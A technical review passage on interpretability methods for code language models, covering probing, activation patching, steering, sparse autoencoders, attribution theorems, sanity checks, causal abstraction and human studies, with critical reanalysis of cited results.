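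- Let A be a signal for the type plus some noise, and let B be the noise alone. The best probe subtracts B from A, so B has a large weight even though it contains no information about the type.
- Let A determine B, and let B determine the model's output. A classifier that predicts the output from both needs only B, although changing A would change the output.

Statistical tests can rule out a cause more safely than they can establish one. By the rules of Weichwald and colleagues, an activation that is statistically unrelated to the output when tested on its own is not a cause of it, unless several influences cancel out. Showing that an activation does affect the output requires changing the activation, which is much easier in a neural network than in a brain.

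### Reading the state of a program

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a robot that moves around a grid. Each training text contained five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its resulting grid. The text never included the robot's positions in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grids.

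As the model wrote each instruction, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe reached a combined accuracy of 63.2%, and a small two-layer network reached 82.3%.

These results alone do not establish that the model keeps track of the robot, because its activations may contain only a list of the instructions so far, from which the probe has learned to work out the position. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings and calculated where the robot would have gone. They then trained new probes to predict these alternative states from the same activations. If the activations contain only a list of instructions, the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the old ones.

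| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the robot's state. The larger drops, in the last column, are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Two of the five instructions originally pick up or put down markers, which does not affect anything the probes predict, but under the reassigned meanings four of the five turn the robot. This makes the robot's direction harder to work out, even from a plain list of instructions.

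Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it only mirrors the robot's path, but it produced drops of just 1.7 to 5.9 points. Some of the drop may come from the resulting grids in the prompt, which show the robot's final position only under the original meanings.

This intervention changes the meanings and the probe but leaves the language model unchanged, so it does not test whether the model uses the robot's state to choose the next instruction. Probe accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs in the second half of training, but so would anything else that improves during training. A direct test would be to edit the activations until the probe outputs a different position, then check whether the next instruction changes to match. Jin and Rinard mention an earlier study that did this with a model of the board game Othello and found that the model's later moves fitted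 the edited board.

### Patching and ablation

Suppose a model reads `def total(prices):` and then `for p in`, and correctly predicts `prices`. A researcher who wants to know where the network stores this name can use activation patching, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) sets out in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
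2. In the corrupt run, the model processes a prompt without the relevant information. Here, the parameter could be `orders` instead of `prices`.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, except that the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The usual measure is a difference in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose the logit of `prices` minus that of `orders` is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 2 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

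(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

The result depends on the measure. If the model could choose only between these two names, the probabilities of `prices` would be 0.95, 0.12 and 0.88, and the same patch would restore 91% of the effect.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupt activation into the clean run. The two directions can give different results, for the same reason that preserving and destroying a prediction gave different answers for the sorting cues. Suppose two attention heads both supply the name and either is enough. Patching one clean head into the corrupt run restores the whole effect, but patching one corrupt head into the clean run changes nothing. Each head restores 100% of the effect, so the shares add up to 200% and are not portions of a whole. If both heads are necessary, patching in one clean head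 restores nothing, and patching in one corrupt head removes the whole effect.

A patch may also work for reasons unrelated to the name. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls to test for this. The first copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected group. The original patch has to restore more than either control.

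In ablation, which needs no second prompt, the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average, and records what the model can no longer do. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating 14,304 neurons, about 1% of the total, reduced the share of programming problems solved within three attempts to zero in every target language. The study classes these neurons as language-agnostic, meaning not specific to one programming language. The result is global because it concerns a whole benchmark, but it is hard to interpret because the model would score zero whether it had lost a skill specific to programming or the ability to write any coherent text.

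### A circuit that completes docstrings

Researchers can trace a circuit, a small set of components that together account for a behaviour, by patching many components in turn. One such circuit lets a four-layer, attention-only Transformer complete lists of parameters in Python docstrings. For example, if a function takes `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring has so far described `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`.

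Researchers patched 50 prompts with randomly chosen names, corrupting a different piece of information each time. The results suggest that the circuit works as follows:

- In the function's definition, two heads pass information about `size` along to the position of the next parameter, `files`.
- In the docstring, a head finds `size`, the last parameter described, and copies information about it to the position where the next name belongs.
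- Two heads in the last layer use this information to find the parameter that follows `size` in the definition, and copy `files` to the output.

One head takes part in both of the first two steps, so a label such as "the head that copies the previous token" would describe only half of what it does.

To test the circuit, the researchers kept eight heads and overwrote all the others with activations from corrupted prompts. The eight heads chose the right name in 42% of cases, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% by chance. Adding three more heads raised the score to 58%. The prompts in this test had extra parameters in the definition, so the model could not succeed just by counting lines.

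The whole model's score rose to 72% when the researchers removed two of its heads, so some heads make the prediction worse. A circuit that leaves out harmful heads can therefore match the whole model's score even if it also lacks some useful ones, so a matching score does not show that the circuit is a complete account.

### When a comment contradicts the code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied patching to larger models and to a more practical problem, comments or names that contradict the code. They wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the words and the code agree. The second changes the words, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, for example from 0 to 1. Each change keeps the number of tokens the same, so token positions correspond across all three versions.

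They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, one of them trained specifically for Python. The models had to predict a function's output and write three unit tests for the function. All four frequently followed the misleading words, and conflicts significantly reduced correctness in both tasks.

These results don't show how often this happens in ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that caused a conflict for at least one of the models when predicting output. If a conflict means a wrong answer, this selection guarantees an error in at least a quarter of all combinations of model and pair. The selection matters less for the patching, which needs cases where the model's behaviour changes.

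The residual stream is the vector at a token's position, to which each layer adds its result. For each layer and token, they copied this vector from one version of the prompt into another and measured whether the model's preference shifted between the two versions' answers. In the early layers, copying had the most effect at the changed words or code. In the middle layers, the effect moved to a few other tokens, and in the late layers to the end of the prompt.

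The beginning and end of this pattern follow from how a Transformer works. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the changed tokens, so only a patch there can have an effect. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, so only a patch there can have an effect. In the layers between, the information could have spread across the whole function, so it is informative that only a few tokens carry it.

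For the unit tests, Abdelsalam and colleagues gave the model an assertion that stopped just before the expected value, such as `assert compute(4) ==`, and patched again. Patches now also had an effect at tokens in the assertion, though some effect there was again inevitable because the prompt ended inside the assertion.

Each patch gives a local result about one pair of prompts, and the overall pattern comes from 45 short functions written for the study. Abdelsalam and colleagues hope that such work will help detect conflicts before they affect a model's output. Patching cannot do this directly because it needs a matching version without the conflict, which a developer with an outdated comment does not have. It could show where to place a probe, but researchers would then have to test it on unfamiliar code.

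### Steering type predictions

Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every input, so a researcher can test whether one change works across a collection of programs. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) used steering to study how models fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript.

They started with type annotations in GitHub code that StarCoderBase, an open code model, predicted correctly. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the model made a mistake. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, although the correct type was still `dict`.

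For each layer ℓ, they subtracted the activations for the edited program, xᵢ⁻, from those for the original, xᵢ⁺, and averaged over n pairs:

t_ℓ = (1/n) Σ [A_ℓ(xᵢ⁺) − A_ℓ(xᵢ⁻)]

Here A_ℓ is the residual stream at the last token before the prediction. Lucchetti and Guha added these vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model processed new programs it had got wrong after the same kinds of edit. The table gives the share of these errors that steering corrected in the one-billion-parameter model, and the share that a random vector corrected.

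| Edit | Python: steering, random | TypeScript: steering, random |
|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90%, 10% | 75%, 11% |
| Remove other annotations | 48%, 20% | 41%, 31% |
| Rename variables | 24%, 17% | 29%, 26% |
| All of these | 36%, 16% | 51%, 11% |

This is a global result, because one set of vectors worked on hundreds of unseen programs. Vectors from TypeScript also transferred to Python, where they corrected 85% of the errors caused by renaming types. Fine-tuning the model did about as well as steering on these errors.

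Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits prevent it from detecting that it should predict a type. The evidence is good for renamed types but much weaker for renamed variables, where steering outperformed a random vector by only 7 points in Python and 3 in TypeScript.

Another explanation is that the vectors cancel the effect of odd names. The example edits insert placeholders such as `Type0` and `__tmp0`. If the placeholders are similar in both languages, that would explain why the vectors transfer. Trying the same vectors on errors caused by ordinary but misleading names, such as a dictionary called `count`, would help test this explanation.

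The model got every test case wrong before steering, so steering could only improve the score. The experiment therefore does not measure how many correct predictions the same vectors would turn into errors.

### A direction for correct code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025) measured both effects in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each number, called a feature, is meant to correspond to a single concept, whereas one neuron may respond to both Python syntax and Korean text.

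Researchers applied existing autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that solved 29.9% of the problems in the MBPP benchmark. They looked for features at the end of the prompt that distinguished the problems the model solved from those it failed.

One feature predicted wrong solutions with an F1 score of 0.821, which is no better than flagging every solution as wrong. F1 combines recall, here 98.5%, with precision, the share of flagged solutions that are actually wrong, here 70.3%. Because 70.1% of all solutions were wrong, flagging everything would give a precision of 70.1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.824. Tahimic and Cheng nevertheless call the feature's predictions reliable and suggest using it as an alarm.

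They also report that F1 rose to 0.986 when the model sampled its tokens more randomly. Code sampled this way fails more often, and flagging every solution would give the same F1 if about 97% of them failed.

To steer the model, they added the direction of a different feature, one that was active mainly before correct solutions. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At its usual pass rate, the model solves about 299 of 1,000 problems. Steering would fix about 28 of the 701 failures and break about 44 of the 299 successes, so the model would solve fewer problems overall.

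Tahimic and Cheng therefore recommend steering only when the alarm predicts an error. By their figures, however, the alarm flags about 98% of all solutions, including about 292 of the 299 correct ones, so selective steering would be almost the same as constant steering.

They also removed the steering direction from the model by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, while removing a control feature broke 19.0%. The direction clearly matters, but this result doesn't show that it represents correctness. After its removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be necessary for starting to write code, whether correct or not. The control was a single feature from layer 1, whereas the steering feature came from layer 16, so several equally active features from layer 16 would have made a fairer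 comparison.

Tahimic and Cheng also advise programmers to prioritise test cases over long descriptions, because steering towards correct code increased the model's attention to the tests. Prompt experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest otherwise, since removing the description lowered accuracy more than removing the examples.

### Graphs of a single line

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigate whether a model's internal computation can be used to identify which lines of the code it writes are wrong. For each line, they construct an attribution graph that describes how internal features contributed to the output.

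He and colleagues make the graph by replacing part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but approximates what that part computes using a few active features. They hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes the influence of one feature on another linear. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature, the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. Error nodes account for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. They then delete the weak connections.

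A second program summarises each graph in statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of connections, and learns to predict from them whether the line is correct. A version of Gemma-2-2B generated the code in Python, Java and C++. He and colleagues report that this method predicts correctness more accurately than methods based on the model's output or on simpler measurements of its activations.

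Each graph is a local explanation, and the classifier summarises many of them globally. The classifier is a kind of probe, so the rule about decoders applies to it. The line `return result` probably has a simpler graph than a nested condition and is less likely to contain a mistake, so the classifier could succeed by recognising difficult lines. Comparing correct and incorrect lines of the same length and syntax would test this.

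The individual statistics also overlap a good deal between correct and incorrect lines. The two groups differ in their average number of active features by about half a standard deviation. If the numbers are normally distributed, a random line from the group with the higher average would have more active features than a random line from the other group only about 64% of the time. GPT-4o labeled the lines as correct or incorrect, which adds more uncertainty.

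An error node measures how badly a transcoder imitates the model. He et al. interpret a large influence from error nodes as a sign that the model relies on "opaque heuristics", but the model could be following a sensible procedure that the transcoder never learned to represent.

They also report that intervening on nodes in the graph corrected faulty code, and conclude that the graph captures how the model generates code. A successful repair is causal evidence about the nodes they changed, but it does not establish that density or the other statistics cause errors.

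### Whether a circuit belongs to a task

A graph or circuit is more useful if it describes a whole task rather than one prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits do this in five general language models. A good circuit should be consistent, meaning that different examples of a task yield similar circuits, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks yield different ones.

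Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, were consistent but not specific, because nearly all of them contained the same blocks. If a model has 26 blocks and every circuit includes 24 of them, any two circuits share at least 22, even if one closes brackets and the other translates French. Circuits made of single neurons were specific but not consistent. Preliminary results suggested that circuits made of features, as in attribution graphs, were neither consistent nor specific.

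Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Both results can be true, since a different set of prompts may yield a different 100 neurons, and more than one circuit can sometimes account for the same behaviour. For code, a researcher could find a circuit for variable names in one project and test whether it still works in another.

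*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, aims and experimental settings make it hard to judge how well sparse autoencoders work.

### What these methods require

All of these interventions require access to a model's activations, and usually its weights, so outside researchers can apply them only to open models. The amount of computation varies widely. Lucchetti and Guha estimate that their whole project took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, and calculating the steering vectors took only a small part of that. Patching every position takes more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers, it requires 3,200 runs for one pair in one direction. At that length, patching both conflicting versions of 45 functions in both directions would require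 576,000 runs per model.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also need training for each model, unless someone has already published a set, as Google has for Gemma 2. Arora and colleagues avoid this training by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons.

Researchers also need a hypothesis before they start. Changing `prices` to `orders` shows where a model carries the parameter's name, but both prompts have the same indentation, so the experiment cannot show whether the model also relied on indentation.

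## Theorems and tests that show when explanations mislead

Attribution scores can mislead because models that behave in opposite ways may receive the same scores. Similarly, several incompatible explanations of one network may pass the same experiment on its activations. Theorems establish how severe both problems can be, and existing tests catch some of the failures.

### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

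A developer who looks at a feature's score usually wants to know whether changing the feature would change the output, and in which direction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, using the scores to predict this is no more reliable than guessing.

The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

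Suppose a model computes f(x) = x² − x, the input is x = 1, and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output at 1 is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.64, so any complete method must give x a score of −0.64. A reader would conclude that x lowers the output, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output from 0 to 0.11. The score measures how the output at 1 differs from the average output at distant values, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change in x.

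The theorem treats the question as a choice between two behaviours near the input, such as ignoring the feature and responding to it. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that ignore the feature, that a reader correctly concludes this from the scores. Sensitivity is the equivalent for models that respond to it. For every way of reading the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

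Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. One can then give the score any chosen value by changing the model only further from the input, so the score doesn't restrict how the model behaves near it.

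This result is for the worst case among all such models, and training might tend to produce models with more informative scores. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, on average over random models of the form axⁿ − x, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. That figure seems to require a baseline with a mean of 0, as in the example above, although the published statement omits this condition. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.8, the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

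Their experiments are stronger evidence about real models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the changes in output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the datasets contained code.

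Code also differs from these inputs in having discrete tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a token that is either present or deleted has only two. The two sorting cues still illustrate the same failure, because their Shapley values are the same whether either cue alone is enough or both are necessary.

### Asking the model directly

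Running the model on many inputs near the original can succeed where the scores fail, because it measures the behaviour in question. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in the feature. To find out whether the output moves by ε or more within a distance δ, a developer tries n random values and concludes that the model responds if any of them changes the output. This never raises a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a response is at least

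1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. A model whose output can change more abruptly needs more runs, about 640 if L is 100. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs even when L is 1, because the runs required grow exponentially with the number of features.

Developers can often list the changes that matter to them. Testing 30 alternative names for a variable takes 30 runs and shows how the model responds to those names, but not to others.

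Correlated features also cause a problem when a team retrains its model. If names and docstrings always agree in the training data, one model may rely on the name and another, equally accurate, on the docstring. A ranking that stays the same across both models must therefore be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, generalises this to the claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (which here means that it puts all the features in order) when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. Reporting a tie between the name and the docstring avoids the contradiction but leaves the developer without a ranking of the two.

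### Scrambling the weights

Some attribution methods produce scores that hardly depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test for this, in which the researcher computes an explanation, replaces the model's weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same does not describe what the model learned, because the weights contain everything it learned. For a model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights and passes the test.

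The researcher can scramble the weights all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer. A second check compares the explanation with one from a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two methods for highlighting parts of an image, gave results that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to scrambled weights in the image experiments of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

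*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. If an image contains one prominent object, a saliency method may highlight it for both a trained model and a random one. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this check because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and gave visibly different results for the random one. A similar check for code could use functions in which two variable names suggest different answers.

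Failing the check on a suitable input is strong evidence against an explanation, but passing is weak evidence for it. For example, a method that generated random scores using the model's weights as a seed would pass, because its scores would change each time the weights were scrambled.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the check to other kinds of explanation, including causal ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

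To prevent such results in AI research, the paper recommends running the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well as the real one. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 randomised networks. When probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from their randomised counterparts. Much of this information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A probe that detects loops in code could succeed for the same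 reason, since the keyword `for` is in the input.

The choice of random network determines what the control tests. Scrambling every weight tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained token vectors and scrambling the later layers tests whether those layers did. Some of these controls need only one more pass through the model, so the extra computation is not a good reason to omit them.

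### Many accounts of one small network

Comparing a trained network with random ones can rule out a mechanism that doesn't exist, but several descriptions of an actual mechanism may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

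Eighty-five circuits in the network still computed XOR after the rest of the network was removed. The neurons of each circuit could be assigned logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 536 ways that were consistent with the activations.

They also started from proposed algorithms and looked for neurons that might implement them. One way to compute XOR is to calculate OR and AND, and output 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. For the inputs 1 and 0, AND is 0 and the output is 1. For 1 and 1, AND is 1. If certain neurons represent AND, copying their activations from the second run into the first should change the output to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This is activation patching with a predicted result. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network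 with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced these numbers, so models that have to use their neurons more efficiently may be less ambiguous. It is unclear which effect is stronger in a large code model.

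These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, a difference most developers would not care about. The circuit search also shows only that part of the network is enough to produce the output, a limitation it shares with SIVAND's search for code fragments. But the two algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy passed a stricter causal test, and they still describe different computations.

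### More interventions, fewer candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses an example to show how such ambiguity arises and what can reduce it. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher proposes four circuits and, for each one, sets every node outside it to 0.

| Circuit | Output without intervention | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
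|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |
| Neither | Wrong when X = 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

Without interventions on the nodes, the circuits with A alone, B alone, and both nodes are equally good. Choosing the smallest does not help, because A alone and B alone are the same size and play identical roles. With the interventions, only the circuit with both nodes remains. Adding interventions can reduce the number of perfect candidates but never increase it, though in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

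Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Whether uniqueness matters depends on the use. Either single-node circuit is enough to predict the network's normal output. But if a developer wants to stop a model from copying outdated names, and either of two pathways is enough for the copying, disabling only the one in the reported circuit will not stop it. Reporting both candidates would be safer than choosing one arbitrarily.

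### Flexible maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. Under this theory, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the theory also permits nonlinear ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

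- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can assign that pattern the value the algorithm's variable has for that input. When an intervention changes the variable, the map can select a pattern that makes the network produce the required output. The match then comes from the map's flexibility and gives no information about how the network computes its answer.

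Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

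One remedy is to allow only simple maps. In these experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the largest model, with 410 million parameters, and only after it was fully trained. The restriction is reasonable if models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage stronger. They also point out that even linear maps sometimes outperformed the model itself, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

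Another remedy is to test the map on interventions not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. For a code model, a researcher could fit the map on some projects and test it on others with different naming conventions. If the two sets shared names, the test would be much easier to pass, even with new functions.

### Causal graphs that change with the data

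Estimates from collections of code depend on a causal graph. Palacio and colleagues drew the graph for do_code by hand, Ji and colleagues learned graphs from data on prompts, and CausalSE uses causal discovery to check its graphs. *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) tests how stable learned graphs are in software research.

One study ran four common causal discovery algorithms on 23 datasets about software defects, configuration and project management. It compared the causal graphs from different projects, from consecutive versions of a program, from different 90% samples of the same data, and from slightly different settings of an algorithm. By its measure, these changes altered more than half of the arrows.

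The same algorithm found opposite causal directions between code size and bugs in two versions of Ant, a tool for building Java programs. In the graph for version 1.7, the number of lines caused bugs, while in the graph for version 1.5, bugs affected how many methods a class could call, which in turn affected the number of lines. The direction determines whether length is a confounder or a mediator. In the earlier example of long and short functions, this changed the estimated effect of bugs from 0 to 0.6.

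The instability may be smaller than reported. Hulse and colleagues use the Jaccard index, here the share of all arrows in either graph that appear in both. When they applied two randomly chosen algorithms to the same dataset, the median index was 0.25, and they concluded that one algorithm usually misses three quarters of the arrows the other finds. But if both graphs have 20 arrows, an index of 0.25 means they share 8, so each algorithm misses 60% of the other's arrows. The index also treats arrows that point in opposite directions as a complete mismatch. Hulse and colleagues warn that comparing random pairs of algorithms may exaggerate the problem, and graphs from consecutive releases of the same project were much more stable.

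Some disagreement about causal direction is unavoidable, because if two properties of code are correlated and nothing else is known about them, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses the same proof technique for this ambiguity as for the ranking of correlated features.

Hulse and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds across the many graphs the data could produce. A researcher could estimate the effect of bugs under each graph and report the whole range. If length is a confounder in 70 of 100 graphs, giving an effect of 0, and a mediator in the other 30, giving an effect of 0.6, the average of 0.18 would match neither effect. Knowing how the data arose may settle the direction of causation between length and bugs, as it does for pairs of buggy and fixed functions.

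### Testing methods on a planted cause

The most direct way to compare explanations is to test them on a model for which the researcher already knows what drives the predictions. For example, a researcher could train a vulnerability detector on data in which every function with a variable called `qx7` is labeled "vulnerable". If adding or renaming `qx7` then reliably switches the prediction, the researcher knows that a good explanation should identify that variable name.

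The evaluations of FeatureSHAP, signal awareness and WheaCha come close to a direct comparison of causal and attribution methods on a code model whose behavior has a known cause. However, the researchers did not know beforehand what the models relied on, so these evaluations cannot establish which kind of method would find the cause more often.

The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues don't fill this gap either. They used repeated changes to the input as the standard for judging attribution scores, so a method that makes the same changes would score best by definition.

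A benchmark with a single planted trigger would also be too easy. If `qx7` alone raises the probability of a warning from 0.1 to 0.9, then deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give it a score of 0.8. The methods differ when there are two triggers, as they did for the sorting cues. A useful benchmark would include one model for which either trigger is enough and another that needs both. It would test whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens after each possible deletion, as well as whether it identifies the tokens that matter.

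Researchers could test do_code similarly by inserting a trigger with a known effect on cross-entropy, mostly into long functions, and checking whether the estimate matches that effect. Repeating the analysis without function length would show how far a missing confounder moves the estimate and whether any refutation test detects the omission.

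## What developers make of the explanations

An explanation that correctly identifies a planted cause is of little use if developers misread it. Studies with people have mostly measured whether explanations match programmers' reasoning and whether programmers like them, but a developer can agree with an explanation and rate it highly while drawing a false conclusion about the model. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help people do a task correctly.

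### Overlap with programmers' reasons

Khati and colleagues invited 86 people to their study of CodeQ and kept 37 valid responses, from 15 researchers and 22 students. Participants looked at five Python completions and five Java tests, and eight of the ten contained errors. They marked the tokens they considered responsible for selected outputs before they saw CodeQ's rationales.

The Jaccard similarities, 0.074 for completion and 0.306 for test generation, depend on the length of the rationale. If a rationale of 20 tokens includes all three tokens that a participant marked, the similarity is only 3/20, or 0.15. Two programmers would not mark exactly the same tokens, so the similarity between participants would be a more realistic upper limit than 1.

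If a programmer marks `if` as the reason for `else`, a low score can arise in two ways:

| What the model uses | What the explanation names | Overlap with the programmer | Is the explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | `if` | High | Yes |
| `if` | Indentation | Low | No |
| Indentation | Indentation | Low | Yes |
| Indentation | `if` | High | No |

Changing the `if` and the indentation separately and rerunning the model might help tell the two cases of low overlap apart, but asking more programmers would not.

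### One model, several measures of attention

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, using 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. Two of the researchers marked the words they considered essential in each task description, on average about 7 out of 30. The team then used 12 methods to rank the words by their importance to six models. Six methods used attention weights, four used gradients, and the other two were SHAP and BERT masking, which replaces one word at a time with a word that BERT suggests and measures how much the generated code changes.

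F1 scores for the ten highest-ranked words averaged between 40% and 51% across five of the models, depending on the method. Kou and colleagues conclude that language models do not reason about programming tasks as people do.

The scores vary too much between methods to support that conclusion. For the model CodeGen, the five highest-ranked words had an F1 score of 9% when ranked by first-layer attention, but 47% when ranked by BERT masking. The model and the tasks were the same, so the difference comes from the method. GPT-4 overlapped least with the programmers under BERT masking, but under SHAP its top ten words overlapped slightly more than those of any other model.

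CodeParrot had the highest score for ten words, 61%, but solved only 3.6% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 67%. Focusing on the same words as a programmer evidently doesn't ensure that a model programs well.

Chance accounts for some of the overlap. If a description has 15 words and the programmers marked five of them, ten words picked at random would score 44% on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.14 to 0.31 for the top ten words. A third researcher who labelled 164 of the tasks agreed with the first two at 0.64 on a similar scale, so people probably agree with each other more than with these rankings.

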